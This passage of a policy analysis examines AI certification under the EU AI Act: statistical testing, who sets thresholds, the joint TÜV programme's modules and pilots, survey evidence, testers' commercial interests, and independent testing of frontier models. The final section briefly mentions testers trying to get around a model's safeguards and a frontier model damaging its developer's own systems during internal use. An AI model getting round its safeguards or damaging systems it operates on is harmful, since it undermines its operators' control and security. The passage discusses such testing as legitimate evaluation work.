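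Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, all from the organisations behind this approach, warned in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) that the draft Act's conformity assessment had inadequate measures for checking accuracy, robustness and transparency. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which had a commercial interest in more testing. The criticism is still reasonable, since a provider with excellent documents can have a system that performs badly.

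TÜV AUSTRIA already sells certification based on the catalogue. A September 2026 company press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS), advertised the certification through TRUSTIFAI, TÜV AUSTRIA's joint venture with its research partners. Certified systems have an annual monitoring audit and need recertification after three years, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* page. An annual audit may be too infrequent for a provider that updates its model every month.

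*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), by Buscemi and colleagues, takes a broader approach and is also independent of TÜV AI.Lab. It breaks the Act's obligations into elements that someone can test, verify or document, and maps them to controls, which examine things such as procedures and records, and to tests, which measure the data or the system itself. The aim is to give regulators, developers, auditors and the organisations that use AI a common language.

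For the CV sorter, a control might be that a named person approves each new version, while a test would measure how many qualified applicants the new version rejects. Separating controls from tests helps an assessor notice when a file contains many procedures but no measurements. TÜV AUSTRIA's method is better suited to deciding whether a measured error rate is good enough, because it ties the result to a defined domain and a minimum requirement. It is less useful for duties such as human oversight, where much of the evidence does not come from random samples.

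### Who sets the threshold

Even with precise criteria, someone still has to judge what is acceptable. Statistics can show that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, but not that 1 per cent is acceptable. Hauschke and Hildebrandt accept this. VDE SPEC 90012 sets no minimum grade and leaves that decision to companies, users or public authorities. It quotes an earlier report's view that people have to make normative decisions at every stage, from choosing the values to choosing the observables.

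MISSION KI and TÜV AUSTRIA both respond by tying the target to the possible harm. Errors that can lose someone a job should face a stricter limit than errors in recommending sofas. Setting the target before the test also stops a provider from adjusting it to fit the result. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* gives a more modest answer, that breaking a duty into separate checks at least shows where someone has to use judgement.

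These are good answers to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary, but they do not settle who should choose the thresholds. A lenient threshold is easier to meet and takes fewer test cases to prove. Showing that the CV sorter wrongly rejects fewer than 5 per cent of qualified applicants takes only 59 test cases without an error, instead of 299. A notified body can challenge a threshold it considers too lenient, but internal control includes no such check.

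## The joint TÜV certification programme and the case for wider independent testing

On 26 November 2026, at a conference in Berlin, the heads of the TÜV organisations launched a certification programme that TÜV AI.Lab had developed. It is their first joint programme for AI, and it is voluntary. A company will be able to pay for an independent check of its AI system against shared criteria, then show the certificate to customers and business partners.

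Individual TÜV companies already had their own AI certificates. TÜV SÜD, for example, offers a mark for low-risk AI. According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, the tests depend on the application and cover robustness, data handling, functional safety and energy efficiency. One suitable product would be a group of mobile robots that coordinate their routes through a factory. It is unclear whether the joint certificates will replace such marks.

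The start of the joint programme seems to have been delayed. In its press release of 7 September 2026, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, the TÜV-Verband expected certification to be available from the end of the year. In November it promised regular operation in 2027, so the delay could range from a few weeks to most of a year.

### What the three modules cover

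Companies can buy the programme's three modules separately. According to the TÜV-Verband, how much evidence they must provide depends on how they use the system and how risky that use is. Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that experience from the pilots will inform the criteria, so they were apparently not final at the launch. The published descriptions of the modules are also short, so a buyer has to infer much of what each certificate would mean.

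AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class. The furniture shop's recommendation system would be a typical candidate. A certificate would show that an outside assessor had found that the system met these requirements, which a MISSION KI self-assessment could not show. It would probably reveal little about risks specific to the shop, such as a sudden run of cot recommendations that reveals a customer's pregnancy to her family. The description also doesn't mention testing the running system, so the certificate may not show how well the recommendations work.

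AI Risk Coverage deals with the risks of the specific use. The assessor uses documents and on-site audits to check how the provider limits them. Suppose a chatbot advises families on care for an elderly parent and might wrongly tell them they have no right to a benefit. The provider might require a trained adviser to review every answer about money. An assessor could read that rule in a document, but would have to visit the office to see whether the adviser really reviews the answers or just clicks "approve".

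A certificate for this module would show that safeguards exist and that staff were following them when the assessor visited, but not how often the chatbot gives wrong answers or how many of them the adviser catches. Its value also depends on how complete the list of risks is. If nobody considered that families might paste a parent's medical records into the chat, the assessor may not check what happens to those records.

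AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs. For the care chatbot, an assessor could enter questions that are misspelt or in dialect and count how often the advice changes when it should not. This module comes closest to the statistical testing of the CV sorter, and its certificate could be the most informative of the three.

But robustness tests of this kind only measure whether answers stay stable, so the chatbot could pass while giving everyone the same wrong answer, such as last year's benefit rates. If the provider can choose which properties the assessor tests, it has a reason to leave out those on which its system performs poorly. A useful certificate would therefore list the tested properties, the thresholds and the software version. The tests are meant to supplement other checks, but each module is available separately, so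 it is also unclear whether a company that buys only AI Assurance would have an on-site audit.

### Whether high-risk systems can take part

Hesse mentions excluding high-risk systems only for AI Core Check, which suggests that the provider of the CV sorter could buy the other two modules. Reserving on-site risk audits for systems that pose little risk would also be odd. However, the TÜV organisations do not appear to have publicly confirmed that high-risk systems are eligible for these modules.

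Even if high-risk systems can take part, their providers will still have to complete the conformity assessment required under Article 43. A TÜV company might one day issue both the voluntary certificate and the legally required one. It would need a designation to issue the second, and would have to follow Annex VII regardless of what it had found in the voluntary assessment.

The voluntary certificate could still save providers work. They could add the test results to their technical documentation and fix any faults before the legal duties begin. If the programme starts in January 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have about 11 months to do this. But the certificate would give no presumption of conformity, so an authority could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

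TÜV SÜD already offers a voluntary attestation of conformity for AI products, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the CE marking. A CV-sorting tool might therefore carry a TÜV mark that the law does not require next to a CE marking that no outsider has checked. Buyers could easily assume that the TÜV mark is mandatory and that the CE marking has been independently checked.

### The pilots

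The pilots had three partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, which, judging by its name, works on nursing care. The pilots were still under way in early September, but by 26 November the TÜV-Verband was describing them as successfully completed.

The TÜV organisations do not appear to have published which systems they assessed, which modules they used or what they found. "Successfully completed" could mean that all three systems met the criteria, or that the procedure was workable and exposed serious faults in them. The second would arguably be a better result for a test method.

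Details of the police pilot would be especially useful. Police software can range from a transcription tool to a system that evaluates the reliability of evidence, which Annex III lists as high-risk. If the police submitted a high-risk system, the pilot would show that at least one module is open to such systems. The police also have fewer commercial reasons than a software company to keep the results secret, although they may have security reasons.

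A joint programme also needs assessors from different TÜV companies to reach the same verdict on the same system. The three pilots, each with a different partner, can show this only if at least two TÜV companies independently assessed one of the systems, and there is no public sign that they did.

### What the survey can show

The TÜV-Verband presented the programme together with a survey by the polling company forsa of a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. Ninety per cent saw risks in AI that nobody can currently assess, and 73 per cent considered voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they trusted most to check the safety of AI, 55 per cent chose independent testing organisations and only 6 per cent the makers.

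With a sample of this size, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 55 and 6 per cent. Germans seem to trust outside testers more than manufacturers, which is unsurprising given how familiar the TÜV car inspection is.

The survey's results call for some caution because its sponsor, the TÜV-Verband, represents the testers whom respondents considered highly trustworthy. The TÜV-Verband also chose which results to put in the headline.

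How pollsters ask about AI also matters. In September the TÜV-Verband reported that 79 per cent of Germans feared incalculable risks from AI. The November figure was 11 points higher for what sounds like much the same worry. Opinion may have changed, or the questions may have differed. Bitkom, which represents digital companies, asked 1,003 people in April 2026 whether they saw AI more as an opportunity or a danger. Sixty-nine per cent chose opportunity, down from 74 per cent a year earlier, and 27 per cent chose danger. Someone can see AI as an opportunity and still think its risks are hard to assess, but each association published a figure that suits its members.

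The survey is weak evidence of demand for the programme. Respondents could call a quality seal important without having to pay for one, and few of them will ever buy software that sorts CVs. To estimate demand, the TÜV organisations would have to ask companies whether they would buy certification, preferably at a stated price. Public trust in the testers also doesn't show that they can test AI well, since few respondents will have known how many areas of AI lack established test methods.

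### The testers' commercial interest

TÜV companies earn more when more products need testing. The AI-generated summary that *Zeit* published online with Jürgens's article describes stricter EU rules as promising the companies lucrative business.

The association's lobbying is consistent with this interest. It registered its work on the 2026 amendments as "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", roughly "in the interests of the testing bodies". Its entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), lists legal certainty and workable procedures for designating notified bodies among its aims. In an older entry, the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2025), the association combines safety and business aims, seeking the highest possible level of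 protection and a functioning single market, based on the important contribution of independent tests and notified bodies.

The TÜV-Verband told the Bundestag in its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für die öffentliche Anhörung am 26. September 2022* (2022) that an independent body must check data sets and algorithms to make sure providers follow the rules against discrimination. That is reasonable for a CV sorter, even though the association has a commercial interest in testing. But that interest gives it less reason to dwell on the cost of testing, or on the danger that a weak certificate makes buyers careless.

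The TÜV organisations respond that buyers need independent testing and shared criteria. Joachim Bühler, managing director of the TÜV-Verband, said that anyone who uses AI in a factory or relies on it for care advice must know what the system can do there and its limits. The organisations had therefore developed common criteria for testing AI independently.

When each TÜV company has its own catalogue of criteria, a provider can look for the easiest one, and buyers can't easily compare the resulting marks. Common criteria would help, but a provider could still look for the most lenient assessor, so the criteria have to be precise enough to leave little room for leniency. They also bind only the companies that use them, and TÜV AUSTRIA, for example, has its own catalogue.

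Even with common criteria, the provider still pays the assessor. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders judge whether a certificate was too easy to get. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023) write in _Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?_ that a certified product should meet verifiable requirements or go through a structured process with effective quality assurance. Buyers can hardly judge whether a product has done either without seeing the requirements.

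TÜV Saarland, which is not one of the lab's owners, has published the requirements for its own seal, so buyers can at least read what it covers. *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) requires providers to monitor the system in operation, keep logs of relevant events for an appropriate period and define procedures for testing it. But words such as "relevant" and "appropriate" leave the assessor with the same problem as Article 15 of the AI Act. The joint programme would have to be more precise to support Bühler's claim.

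### Independent tests for frontier models

The association and the lab also want independent testing of frontier AI, which the joint programme's published modules do not specifically address. Their white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* makes the general case for it. In a press release of 21 September 2026, the TÜV-Verband demanded mandatory tests before especially capable models may go on the market, which either public authorities or independent testing organisations with a public mandate could carry out. The association also wants resources for the European Commission's AI Office and for the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin.

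The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and the Commission can carry out its own evaluations. But the Act does not require an outside assessor to approve a model before launch. The TÜV-Verband's proposal would add that requirement.

The association's members could also profit if testing organisations got the work. A public mandate would reduce the conflict of interest if the state chose and paid the tester, but would reduce it less if the developer paid, as car owners do for the roadworthiness test.

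The developers' own proposals leave them more control. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, writes that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. An assessor might, for example, repeat some of the developer's tests and judge whether its conclusions are well supported. This flexibility is useful because different models need different tests, but it could also let a developer in a hurry to release a model decide that no outside test was needed.

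Weindauer and von Janowski noted in their 2024 slides that the AI Act regulates applications of AI and not the technology as such. Assessing a frontier model is different from assessing a CV sorter, which has a fixed intended use, so an assessor can sample the cases it will handle. A frontier model may write code for one user, explain a diagnosis to another and help a third break into a computer network. There is no single group of cases to sample, so an overall error rate would mean little.

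Testers can instead look for dangerous abilities, for example by giving the model increasingly difficult hacking tasks and trying to get around its safeguards. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks it, because a better prompt or an additional tool might change the result.

Testing before market launch is also less suitable for frontier models. A CV sorter can't reject applicants until somebody uses it, but a developer may use a frontier model internally for months before release. During that time, thieves could steal the model or it could damage the company's own systems. To cover these risks, the tester would have to start before the launch and examine the model, the developer's security and how the developer uses the model internally.
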